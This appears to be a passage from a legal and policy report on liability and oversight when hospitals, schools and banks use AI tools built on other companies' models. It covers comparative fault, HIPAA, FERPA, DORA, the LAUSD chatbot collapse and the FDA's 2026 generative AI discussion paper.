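The Californian would probably sue the hospital, the integrator and the developer. Under *comparative fault*, a jury divides the loss by shares of blame. Suppose it awards $600,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and $400,000 for pain and suffering, and puts 50% of the blame on the hospital, 30% on the integrator and 20% on the developer. California applies joint and several liability to the bills and earnings, so the patient can collect the full $600,000 from any defendant, but each defendant owes only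 its own share of the $400,000. If the integrator is bankrupt, the patient can still collect the $600,000 from the other two, plus $200,000 from the hospital and $80,000 from the developer for pain and suffering, but loses the integrator's $120,000 share.

If the court had instead dismissed the developer because the component it supplied was sound, and the jury had divided the blame equally between the hospital and the integrator, the patient would collect $800,000, all of it from the hospital. The hospital could seek repayment only from the bankrupt integrator. The law of component parts left patients with Vitek's implants in roughly this position, and it gives hospitals a strong reason to care whether their integrators are financially sound.

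The Lithuanian patient can claim the whole loss from the integrator without proving that it was careless. Even if the integrator had never heard of the update, it built its tool on a model that the developer was free to change. A court could easily treat that as consent, which would put the update within the integrator's control. The clinician's failure to notice the omission does not reduce what the integrator owes the patient, because the Directive does not allow a manufacturer to pay an injured person less because a third party also contributed. In California, the signature would be the integrator's best argument for shifting blame to the hospital.

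The developer's position in Lithuania is less certain. It would argue that the model was sound and that the instruction to be concise caused the omission. If the court accepted this, the developer could rely on the defence available to component makers. The patient could reply that a model which drops safety warnings whenever it is asked to be brief is unsafe in any product. Both arguments are reasonable, and the court might decide between them using the developer's own test records. If it found the model defective, the patient could recover full damages from the developer, and the two companies would then divide the cost under national law and their contract.

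The Directive limits repayment between liable companies in one case, by allowing a small software supplier to agree with the company that buys its component that the buyer will not seek repayment. This protection suits a small firm that sells code to a large manufacturer, but in the AI supply chain the sizes are usually reversed. A small integrator may have to compensate the patient in full and then seek a contribution from one of the largest companies in the world.

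## How far do privacy duties follow data from an institution to its AI supplier?

The patient in California may lose against the developer because the developer supplied only part of the discharge tool and is two contracts away from the hospital. U.S. federal health privacy law, however, requires the developer to protect a patient's chart when the tool sends it to the developer's model, even though the developer has no contract with the hospital. Schools and financial firms also give records to AI suppliers, under laws that treat those suppliers quite differently.

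### Health records

Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote privacy and security rules for patient data. The Privacy Rule applies to covered entities and their business associates, and HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*. Covered entities are health plans, claims clearinghouses and most health care providers. Business associates are suppliers that handle patient data for covered entities.

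A hospital may give patient data to a supplier only under a written agreement. The agreement must limit what the supplier does with the data, require it to protect the data and report any misuse, and let the hospital end the contract if the supplier breaks an important term. When the work ends, the supplier must return or destroy the data if it can.

Before 2009, only that agreement bound the supplier. If the supplier lost the hospital's records, the hospital could sue for breach of contract, but regulators could not penalise the supplier, according to the HIPAA Guide's *HHS Confirms When Business Associates Can be Held Directly Liable*. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 made business associates directly liable. HHS set out the details in a 2013 rule, which also covered the suppliers' subcontractors. Many commenters objected that Congress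 never intended this and that HHS lacked the authority, Bloomberg Law reported, but HHS went ahead. Companies had until 23 September 2013 to comply with most of the new requirements, according to Inside Privacy.

In the discharge example, the hospital signs an agreement with the integrator, and the integrator signs one with the developer. A company cannot avoid privacy duties by refusing to sign, because its status as a business associate does not depend on an agreement, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) points out. A developer that receives charts through the integrator is therefore a business associate whether or not it signs. HHS guidance on cloud computing offers some relief to a company that had no reason to know it held patient data, if it corrects the problem within 30 days of finding out.

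The developer can still end up with no duties under HIPAA if the integrator removes names and other identifying details before sending the chart, or downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines so that the developer receives nothing. In both cases the same model could write the same faulty sheet.

A supplier that discovers a breach must tell the hospital, which must tell the patients, HHS and sometimes the media. In 2019 HHS listed ten ways in which business associates can be directly liable, including misusing data, failing to secure it and failing to report a breach. The day before it published the list, HHS announced that Medical Informatics Engineering, a business associate that sold electronic records software, had agreed to pay $100,000 and follow a corrective plan, according to JD Supra. Hackers had reached the records of about 3.5 million people. Sixteen states obtained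 a further $900,000 from the company.

Patients receive no part of any federal penalty and cannot sue under HIPAA. Some state courts let them sue for negligence and use the HIPAA rules as evidence of what reasonable care required.

### School records

Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), a school that accepts federal education money may not have a policy or practice of releasing students' records without consent. The consent must come from a parent, or from the student once the student turns 18 or enters college. One exception lets the school share records with "school officials" who have a legitimate educational interest in them.

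Federal regulations let a school treat an outside company as a school official if the company does a job that the school would otherwise give to its own employees. The school must directly control how the company uses and keeps student records, which schools usually try to do through a contract. The company may not pass the records on or use them for other purposes without permission. A chatbot supplier can qualify, and the school then needs no consent from parents to share records with it.

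FERPA imposes its main duties on the school, and the Department of Education enforces them. The department can withhold federal funds, but in the law's first fifty years it never did, no doubt partly because the students would suffer. If a supplier improperly passes records on, the department can bar the school from giving that supplier access to student records for at least five years. The ban could hurt a company with one large customer, but it does not compensate anyone.

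In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the US Supreme Court considered whether a student could enforce FERPA himself. A staff member at Gonzaga, a private university in Washington State, had overheard a conversation suggesting that a student had committed sexual misconduct. She reported the allegation and the student's name to the state agency that certified teachers. The university then refused him the character reference he needed to teach. A jury awarded him more than $1.1 million, including $450,000 for the release of his records in breach of FERPA.

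The Supreme Court threw out the FERPA part by seven votes to two. The student had sued under section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue over violations of their federal rights. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that FERPA gave the student no such right, because Congress had addressed its instructions to the Secretary of Education and was concerned with schools' general policies rather than individual students' files. Congress had also provided a way to complain to the department. Families can still sue under state law, and some states have gone further than FERPA. California, for example, directly prohibits companies that run online services for schools from selling students' information or using it for targeted advertising.

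### The Los Angeles schools chatbot

The Los Angeles Unified School District hired AllHere, a small education technology company, to build a chatbot called Ed for students and parents. Keierleber and Moore (2026), in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*, report that senior district officials were invited to meet AllHere's chief executive in January 2023, together with a consultant close to the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho. Months later the school board approved a $6.2 million contract.

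The district launched its chatbot, Ed, in March 2024, and Carvalho called it a "game changer", according to Education Week (2024). By July, AllHere had furloughed most of its staff, its founder Joanna Smith-Griffin had left, and the district had switched Ed off. Fortune (2026) reported that the district had paid $3 million.

A former AllHere engineer then told the education news site The 74 that the company had broken the district's data rules. The engineer alleged that the software put students' personal information into prompts that did not need it, shared it with other companies and processed it on servers abroad. The district's inspector general began looking into the claims. About a month after the district withdrew Ed, parents and teachers were still asking whether the chatbot had compromised their data, according to LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD’s AI chatbot,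 fails*.

AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. In November federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The Los Angeles Times' *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud* (2024) reports that the alleged victims were investors, and EdWeek Market Brief (2024) adds that the indictment does not address the privacy questions. The court has repeatedly postponed hearings in her case, most recently so that the two sides could discuss resolving it, according to Government Technology. In February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in connection with the contract. He spent his last months as superintendent on paid leave. He denied wrongdoing through his lawyers, and by June prosecutors had not charged him, Education Week (2026) reported.

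Criminal law therefore protected AllHere's investors, and there seems to have been no public ruling on the students' data. If the engineer's account is right, the district probably lacked the direct control that FERPA requires, so the Education Department would naturally have acted against the district. Families could not have sued under FERPA. The school-official exception does not expressly require a supplier to return or destroy records, so families depended on the district to have required this in its contract.

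Under direct liability on the HIPAA model, a regulator could have pursued AllHere for misusing data, but a fine has little effect on a company that cannot pay its staff. It would have helped more if someone could have inspected AllHere's data handling before the launch, or if the company had been required to warn the district that it was running out of money.

### Lenders, banks and their suppliers

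Financial regulators have paid more attention to that earlier stage. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued the Safeguards Rule, which requires financial firms outside the banking system, such as mortgage brokers, payday lenders and tax preparers, to protect customer information. Bank regulators impose similar requirements on banks.

Under the Safeguards Rule, the firm must take reasonable steps to choose suppliers that can protect the data, must require them by contract to do so, and must reassess them periodically according to the risk they present. Since May 2024 it must also report to the FTC within 30 days of discovering the loss of unencrypted data about 500 or more customers. The supplier's duties come from the contract, and the FTC enforces the rule against the firm.

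In 2020 the FTC brought a case against Ascension Data & Analytics, a mortgage analytics firm that had hired OpticsML to turn scanned loan documents into text. OpticsML left the contents on an unprotected server for a year, exposing sensitive details about tens of thousands of borrowers. The FTC alleged that Ascension had violated the Safeguards Rule by failing to check whether its supplier's security was adequate. The settlement required Ascension to run a data security programme and submit to outside assessments, but it did not bind OpticsML. The FTC generally cannot fine a firm for a first violation of the rule, and customers cannot sue under it.

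This arrangement works adequately when the financial firm is bigger or better informed than its supplier. A mortgage broker can question a small scanning company closely and switch to another if the answers are poor. But the broker is unlikely to be able to assess a large AI developer that sells on standard terms, and will probably have to accept an auditor's certificate.

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, bank regulators may examine the work a supplier does for a bank as if the bank were doing it itself. The act allows examiners to visit the supplier's premises, though they decide how often to use that power.

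### Direct supervision under DORA

The European Union has gone furthest with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since 17 January 2025. The act aims to keep these companies running when their technology fails. A bank remains fully responsible for work it outsources, and must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. Those contracts must specify, among other things, where the supplier will process data and how the bank will get it back if the supplier becomes insolvent. Contracts for important functions must also let the bank inspect the supplier and require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect the service.

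DORA then puts some suppliers under direct supervision. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use the registers to identify suppliers that many firms depend on and could not easily replace. For each of these *critical* suppliers, one authority is lead overseer and can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. The authorities' first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 was mainly in the business of training AI models, although the large cloud companies sell access to them.

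A critical supplier that obstructs the overseer faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. It can refuse to follow a recommendation, but the overseer then publishes the refusal. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or stop using the service. Losing every European bank as a customer would probably be worse for a supplier than a fine.

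| Law | Whom it binds | Means of reaching the supplier | Enforcer | Consequences of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Health organisations, business associates and their subcontractors | Direct legal duties, plus a required agreement at each step | HHS and state attorneys general | Penalties and corrective plans; notice to patients |
| FERPA | Schools that take federal money | The school's direct control over its use of records | Department of Education | Possible loss of funds; a ban on sharing records with the supplier |
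| Safeguards Rule | Financial firms outside banking | The firm's selection, contract and reassessment | FTC | An order against the firm |
| DORA | Financial firms; critical technology suppliers | Required contract terms, plus direct oversight of critical suppliers | National regulators; a lead overseer | Sanctions on the firm; penalties for obstruction; an order to stop using the supplier |

None of the four gives the person whose data leaked a right to sue. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation lets that person claim compensation from the supplier as well as from the institution that hired it.

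### The same records in a consumer chatbot

Suppose the patient, home with the discharge sheet, connects her hospital records to ChatGPT and asks whether she can take her antibiotic with warfarin. In July 2026 OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to American adults, letting them connect their medical records and Apple Health data (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records*). In November OpenAI announced that the service would expand to Android, desktop computers and its personal AI agents, with reminders about preventive care (Austria, 2026, *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work*).

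ChatGPT Health receives patients' medical records through b.well, a health data network. JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* concludes that HIPAA does not cover the service, because OpenAI is neither a covered entity nor a business associate when it provides it. HHS explains that a hospital has no HIPAA responsibility for what happens to records after it sends them to an app the patient chose. If the app works on the hospital's behalf, its developer is a business associate and the hospital could be liable for a leak. OpenAI signs business associate agreements with health organisations that buy its professional products, so HIPAA can cover a blood test result that OpenAI holds for a hospital but not the copy it holds for the patient.

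The hospital cannot refuse to send the records merely because it distrusts the app. A final HHS rule published on 19 November 2026 will also make the transfer easier. It takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, and health organisations must comply about six months later. The rule cuts the time for answering a patient's request from 30 days to 15, with one possible extension, and provides for free transfers to personal health apps (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Patients have good reasons to want their records quickly, but from mid-2027 more of those records will move, and faster, to companies outside HIPAA.

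Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center warned that connecting records to ChatGPT Health "would remove the HIPAA protection from those records". EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) also quotes an article claiming that only OpenAI's terms of service govern the data, and that no federal law stops the company from selling a diagnosis the way HIPAA stops a hospital. The article is right about HIPAA but goes too far about federal law in general, because the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices by almost any company. The FTC warned in 2024 that quietly changing privacy terms to allow new uses of data people had already handed over could be such a practice.

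The HITECH Act, which made business associates directly liable, also required the FTC to issue its Health Breach Notification Rule for companies outside HIPAA that offer *personal health records*. Under 2024 amendments, a product can count as one if it can draw information from several sources, even if it takes health information from only one, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. ChatGPT Health draws on both medical records and Apple Health, so the rule very probably covers it. After a breach, the company must notify the people affected, the FTC and sometimes the media. Its suppliers must notify the company, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024).

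Under the amended rule, a breach includes a company deliberately sharing data without authorisation, as well as an attack by hackers. In 2023, in the FTC's first case under the rule, GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines, agreed to pay $1.5 million after sharing users' prescriptions and health conditions with Facebook and Google despite promising not to. The promise mattered a great deal, because a company that openly asks for permission to use health data for advertising, and gets it, faces much less legal risk. HIPAA limits what a hospital or its supplier may do with records even if the patient has never read a privacy policy, whereas the FTC's protection depends heavily on what the company told its users.

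### Bills to close the gap

At least 11 states have passed their own health privacy laws since 2018, according to New York Focus' *Lawmakers Take Another Crack at Protecting New Yorkers’ Health Data* (2026). Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023, among the strictest, requires consent for collecting health data beyond what a requested service needs, lets people withdraw that consent, and allows them to sue.

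New York has also tried to pass a consumer health privacy law. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the first bill in December 2025, and the legislature passed a revised version in June 2026. The law firm McDermott, in *New York tries again to pass a consumer health privacy law*, thought this version had a chance of being signed. It would take effect within six months of Hochul signing it.

The main federal proposal is S. 3097, the Health Information Privacy Reform Act. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced it in November 2025, and the Senate health committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 July 2026. The committee reported a rewritten text on 4 August, according to the U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2026). The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

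The Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone* describes a bill that would cover health data based on what the data reveals, regardless of who holds it. People could see, correct and move the data a company holds about them, and have it deleted within 30 days. A company would need written permission to sell the data or use it for marketing. HHS and the FTC would enforce the rules, individuals could not sue, and stronger state laws would remain in force.

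The bill gives the agencies 18 months to write most of the rules. The Petrie-Flom Center article predicts that the agencies would write them cautiously, because in June 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down HHS's previous attempt to extend health privacy, a 2024 rule on reproductive health records. It predicts that they would copy much of HIPAA, and so give a step count the same protection as a fertility log.

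The committee also changed the bill's AI requirements. The Senate HELP Committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act* summary describes guidance on how HIPAA's *minimum necessary* standard applies to machine learning. Under that standard, organisations should use no more patient data than a task needs. The reported text orders binding regulations within a year, covering information used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" a model. *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a post by Sahha, a company that sells health data software, quotes this text and points out that "operate" would cover a model answering questions as well as one in training. The committee also deleted a duty on apps to warn users, before generating data such as step counts, that HIPAA would not protect it.

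These measures all concern who may hold the patient's records and how they may use them. If ChatGPT told her that the antibiotic was safe with warfarin, she would have no complaint under any of them as long as the company kept her records secure and used them as promised. Austria adds that a health chatbot's advice can sound complete even when it is based on incomplete records, and argues that a model should disclose which records it relied on. That disclosure would not have helped Scott Winters, the pastor suing OpenAI over his blood clots, because he used an earlier version with no connected records.

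### Full compliance and a missing warning

The same limit applies inside the hospital. Suppose the hospital, the integrator and the developer have signed every agreement HIPAA requires. They encrypt the chart, nobody reads it without permission, and the developer deletes it after writing the draft. If the draft omits the warfarin warning, the Office for Civil Rights has no privacy violation to investigate.

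The HIPAA Security Rule requires business associates to protect the "integrity" of electronic patient data as well as its confidentiality, but it defines integrity as data not having been altered or destroyed in an unauthorised way. The warfarin prescription was still in the chart and on the sheet, so the omission altered nothing. Any argument that treated a bad summary as a security failure would also apply to a doctor's badly written letter.

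DORA goes further than privacy rules because it covers reliability as well as secrecy. It clearly applies if a bank's credit-scoring model goes offline. It is less clear whether it applies when the model stays online but starts refusing good applicants after an update. The bank might argue that the supplier should have reported this as a development, but the supplier could reply that its service was working as agreed. DORA sets no standard for a correct credit decision.

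Privacy duties can make safety failures harder to find. A developer can notice that its model has become worse at drug warnings by examining a sample of the model's drafts, but hospitals often want developers to keep nothing. Without stored drafts, the developer loses one of the few ways to see a pattern across hospitals. A strict "minimum necessary" rule could also cause missed warnings. An integrator trying to send as little data as possible might leave an old prescription out of the prompt, and the model could not warn about that medicine. Once someone notices these conflicts, there are practical answers, such as testing on invented patients or letting the hospital keep the drafts.

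### What a safety law could borrow

Under HIPAA, a company's duties depend on what it does, which may be the law's most useful feature. A developer becomes a business associate by handling patient data for a hospital or its supplier, whatever its contract says. A safety duty could work the same way and apply to any company whose model produces text that an institution uses in caring for patients. A company can usually tell that it is storing medical charts, but it could be harder to tell when this safety duty applies. A developer that receives charts with the identifying details removed, or that has released its model for download, may not know that a hospital relies on the model.

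A developer that has signed a business associate agreement can hardly deny knowing that its model is used in health care. That should already help a patient show that the harm was foreseeable in an ordinary negligence case, though the agreement alone would not show that the developer had been careless.

Privacy law also has a working system for reporting breaches along the chain, in which each company tells the one that hired it and the hospital tells the patients. A similar rule could require a developer to tell its integrators about model updates and known failures, and the integrators to tell their hospitals. But the deadlines would need to be far shorter. HIPAA allows each business associate up to 60 days after discovering a breach to tell its customer, and the hospital another 60 to tell patients. If the developer, the integrator and the hospital each took the maximum, 180 days could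 pass before the patients heard. In the discharge example, the bleed came within a week, so notice would need to arrive before the update to be useful.

Deciding what a company should report is also harder for safety problems than for privacy breaches. A privacy breach is usually a definite event, such as a stolen laptop or a file sent to the wrong company. Language models make some mistakes all the time, and a duty to report every wrong sentence would overwhelm hospitals with notices. A safety rule would need a threshold, such as a fall in the score on an agreed set of test cases, or an omission that has already harmed someone.

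The Security Rule requires organisations to re-evaluate their safeguards periodically and when changes in their operations affect the security of patient data. With little change, the same requirement would work for the accuracy of clinical software. The integrator would have to repeat its tests after a model update, if the developer had told it about the update. The Safeguards Rule likewise requires a firm to reassess its suppliers, but *Ascension* shows the weakness of making only the customer responsible for this. The regulator pursued the customer for failing to check its supplier, after the supplier had already exposed the documents.

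Under an approach like DORA's, one overseer could inspect AI suppliers on behalf of institutions too small to do it themselves. A rural hospital or school district cannot realistically inspect a leading AI developer, and it would be wasteful for thousands of them to make the same inquiries. The overseer would first need something like DORA's registers to find out which institutions depend on which models, and no public record shows this in health care or education. The overseer would also need expertise in how models fail in clinics and classrooms, which financial supervisors don't have. DORA also lets a regulator order banks to stop using a supplier, but that threat is less credible when hospitals have reorganised their wards around a tool and have nothing to replace it with.

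## How can a medical regulator reach a model developer it does not regulate?

The FDA already has much of what it would need to oversee clinical AI. It employs reviewers who understand medicine, it can inspect manufacturers, and it can order a dangerous product off the market. But those powers apply to medical devices and their manufacturers, and a general-purpose model is not usually a device. In August 2026 the agency asked the public how it might learn more about the models inside the devices it reviews, and suggested that developers could send it confidential files.

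### Device makers and intended use

AI is a medical device under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if it is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The FDA typically does not regulate AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing. It infers intended use largely from the maker's labels, advertising and sales material, so the same model can power both a regulated stroke detector and an unregulated billing assistant.

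Most of the duties fall on the company that makes the device. Depending on the device's risk, the company may need the FDA's permission before selling it. It must also run a quality system, investigate complaints and report deaths and serious injuries. Hospitals must tell both the FDA and the maker about deaths that a device may have caused, and tell the maker about serious injuries. Nobody has to send these reports to the company whose model runs inside the device.

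A developer that offers its model for general use makes no medical claim, so it has not made a device. The FDA's quality regulation encourages component makers to follow it but does not require them to, even when they knowingly supply a device part. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act includes components in its definition of a device, so Congress gave the FDA somewhat more authority than the agency uses. But the component must itself have a medical purpose, and a developer can argue that it built its model for general use.

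The FDA therefore reaches suppliers mostly through the device maker. Since February 2026, its quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires a maker to control what it buys and, where applicable, get its supplier to agree in writing to give notice of changes. If the discharge tool were a device, the integrator would have to try to get the notice that was missing in the example, though a small integrator buying on standard terms might not succeed.

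### Software that supports a clinician's decision

The discharge tool may not be a device at all. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some *clinical decision support* software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. To qualify under section 520(o) of the 1938 Act, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device.
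2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's chart or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, not a patient, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The discharge tool plausibly meets the first three. The fourth is harder to meet because, although the clinician can see both drugs on the page, the tool gives no basis for a warning it left out. The integrator could also argue that the tool only does paperwork.

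The FDA's January 2026 guidance made the exclusion easier to use in practice. Its 2022 guidance had generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that, under the guidance, it still matters whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it, and whether the professional can review the software's reasoning.

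Like the learned intermediary doctrine, this exclusion assumes that a clinician who can check the software will do so, which may not happen. The fourth condition concerns only whether the clinician could check. A tool that cites its sources may well meet that condition, yet the dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment were worst at resisting wrong answers when a citation seemed to support those answers.

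The FDA can bring excluded decision support software back under regulation by finding that serious harm is reasonably likely and issuing a final order, but this is a slow way to deal with one faulty product. Congress also requires periodic reports on the risks and benefits of excluded software. In August 2026, the American Hospital Association gave hospitals' views for the latest report in *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input*.

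### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions. On its web page, the FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches the paper discusses or would need new powers.

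Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas about testing before sale fit within existing processes, while those about control after sale may need new authority. Formal policy may also be years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance came years later (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

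The FDA's discussion paper rates each function of a device on two axes. One axis measures how independently the function acts, in four levels: giving information without directing anyone, giving information that directs an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The other measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, gives some of the FDA's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the function only gives information. An AI that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat ranks lower in risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for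 a stroke.

Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. The FDA may also treat functions meant for patients as riskier, because patients are less able to judge an answer. A conversation can start with general information and drift into instructions, so the FDA would examine realistic conversations of several turns. It would also count sending everybody to the emergency department as a harm.

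Lenz compares the scheme to ISO 14971, the standard device makers already use to assess the probability and severity of harm. The scheme replaces probability with the system's independence, because an error is more likely to reach a patient when nobody reviews the output. This works only if reviewers catch errors. In the discharge example, a tool that drafts the sheet for a clinician would rank as safer than an agent that sends it by itself, but the difference could be small if the error is a missing sentence, which the clinician might not notice.

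Covington points out that the FDA doesn't explain how the axes relate to the three existing device classes, or how much testing each position on the axes would require. The paper also leaves open which functions are devices, so an integrator can't use it to find out whether its discharge tool needs FDA review.

### Examining a device like a doctor

Users can type almost anything into a generative AI device, so nobody can test every input and output. The FDA is considering a *competency-based* approach, modelled on the way medicine examines and licenses doctors. It would begin with benchmarking, meaning large numbers of tests outside clinical care. Innolitics lists ten elements, which cover safety, clinical skill, reliability across situations and patient groups, and the conduct of AI agents. One includes knowledge of drug interactions, and another includes whether the device gives consistent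 results when a question is repeated or reworded.

The maker would test the finished product "and not the foundation model standing alone". (A *foundation model* here is a model, usually general-purpose, that others build on.) Such a test could catch an omission like the one in the discharge example, which came from combining two companies' work.

The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The options, from least to most rigorous, are tests on past patients' records, silent use in a live clinic, encounters with trained actors, review of real cases by clinicians, and a prospective study. The FDA doesn't expect a prospective study for every device. When an output has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. Another AI could grade the answers if it were independent of both the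 device maker and the model developer.

Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and doubts that new names will help. She also thinks the FDA should first have explained how a maker should write requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Without such requirements, there is no obvious standard for a pass. A shared examination would at least let reviewers compare products, but it would have to stay out of training data. Innolitics notes that the FDA identifies contamination of public benchmarks as a problem.

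### When another company changes the model

A test before sale covers one version of the device. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real output and watching for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favours this approach, which would also save its clients money, and argues that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Lenz is sceptical because, in her experience, the FDA has been reluctant to let evidence collected after sale fill gaps, even though its guidance already says this is sometimes possible.

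The trade also depends on someone doing the monitoring. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA asks how to divide that work among manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions and professional societies. The FDA's own advisers disagreed about this at a meeting in November 2024. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that some thought responsibility might lie with manufacturers and others with the health systems that use the devices. Some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. That limit is serious for monitoring because the FDA can require a device maker to follow up its product but has little power to make a hospital test one.

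The discussion paper covers the kind of change that caused trouble in the discharge example, an update to the underlying model by its developer. The FDA asks how device makers should detect and assess such updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls. Depending on the change, the maker might only have to record it in its quality system, or might need the FDA's authorisation before using the new version.

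One existing tool is the *predetermined change control plan*. In its original submission, a maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. This suits a maker that retrains its own algorithm, but an integrator cannot describe in advance what a developer will change. The integrator could promise only that no new version will reach patients until the finished product has passed a fixed set of tests. To keep that promise, it needs *version pinning*, in which the developer leaves the old version running unchanged.

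Without pinning, the integrator can detect an update only after it has happened. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning tests every night would be enough to catch unannounced model changes by a cloud supplier. If an update made the tool omit one warning in twenty at random, running the fifty invented cases described earlier on two successive nights would have more than a 99% chance of revealing an omission. The tests would still not protect patients who went home before the first run.

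### A confidential file on the model

The FDA's most direct attempt to reach developers is a voluntary *Foundation Model Device Master File*. It would extend a system the agency already runs for suppliers of materials and parts. An FDA page explains that a supplier may be willing to show its trade secrets to the agency but not to its customers. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), compares the idea to a maker of gel capsules that would not tell a drug company its recipe, although the FDA needs to know it.

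Applied to a model, the process would run roughly as follows.

1. The developer writes a description of its model and sends it to the FDA. The agency would like this to cover the model's architecture, where its training data came from, its known failures in health care, test results for different groups of patients, its safeguards, whether audit logs are available, and "update notification commitments".
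2. The FDA keeps the file confidential. It does not approve the model, and in the existing system its reviewers read a master file only when somebody's application refers to it.
3. An integrator that wants to sell a device built on the model asks the developer for permission to cite the file. If the developer agrees, it authorises the FDA to consult the file for that application. The integrator need not see what is in it.
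4. The integrator submits its own tests of the finished device, and the reviewers read them alongside the file.
5. The FDA decides only about the device. As Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports, the integrator must still show independently that its device is safe and effective.

One file could serve hundreds of integrators, and the FDA would no longer have to guess at the same model's workings in each application. The promise to give notice of updates could matter more than the rest. Under the existing regulation on drug master files, a holder that changes its file must notify in writing everyone it has authorised to cite it. If the FDA had applied a similar rule to models and required notice before the change, the integrator in the discharge example could have tested the new version first. A developer could still decline to file, but one that filed would have a duty to give notice that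 it does not have now.

It is not clear why a developer would volunteer. The FDA acknowledges in the paper that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the file useful. Innolitics suggests that the file could be a selling point, since it would help customers get their devices cleared. But medical devices are probably a small part of a leading developer's business. A file listing a model's failures in health care would also be awkward in a lawsuit, because the developer would find it hard to argue that it had not foreseen medical use.

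The FDA could give developers more reason to file without regulating them, by requiring more evidence for devices whose underlying model has no file. Integrators would then have a reason to prefer developers that file. The requirement would first burden small integrators, which have the least influence over developers, so it would work best if large device makers faced it too. The EU's AI Act instead places documentation duties directly on developers.

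None of this would help if the discharge tool were outside device law, because no integrator would submit an application and no reviewer would open the file. The file is also confidential, so hospitals would learn nothing from it about the model they depend on.

### What the comments asked for

The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups lobbied the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This fits the American Medical Association's wider view that accountability belongs with whoever can best prevent the harm.

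Hospitals took a similar position in an earlier FDA consultation about monitoring AI devices. MedTech Dive reported that they agreed the devices should be monitored after sale but thought manufacturers should do it. Their argument is reasonable for faults that appear in every hospital, but weaker for faults that depend on one hospital's abbreviations or routines, which the manufacturer cannot see. It also does not settle which company is the manufacturer of a tool built on another company's model.

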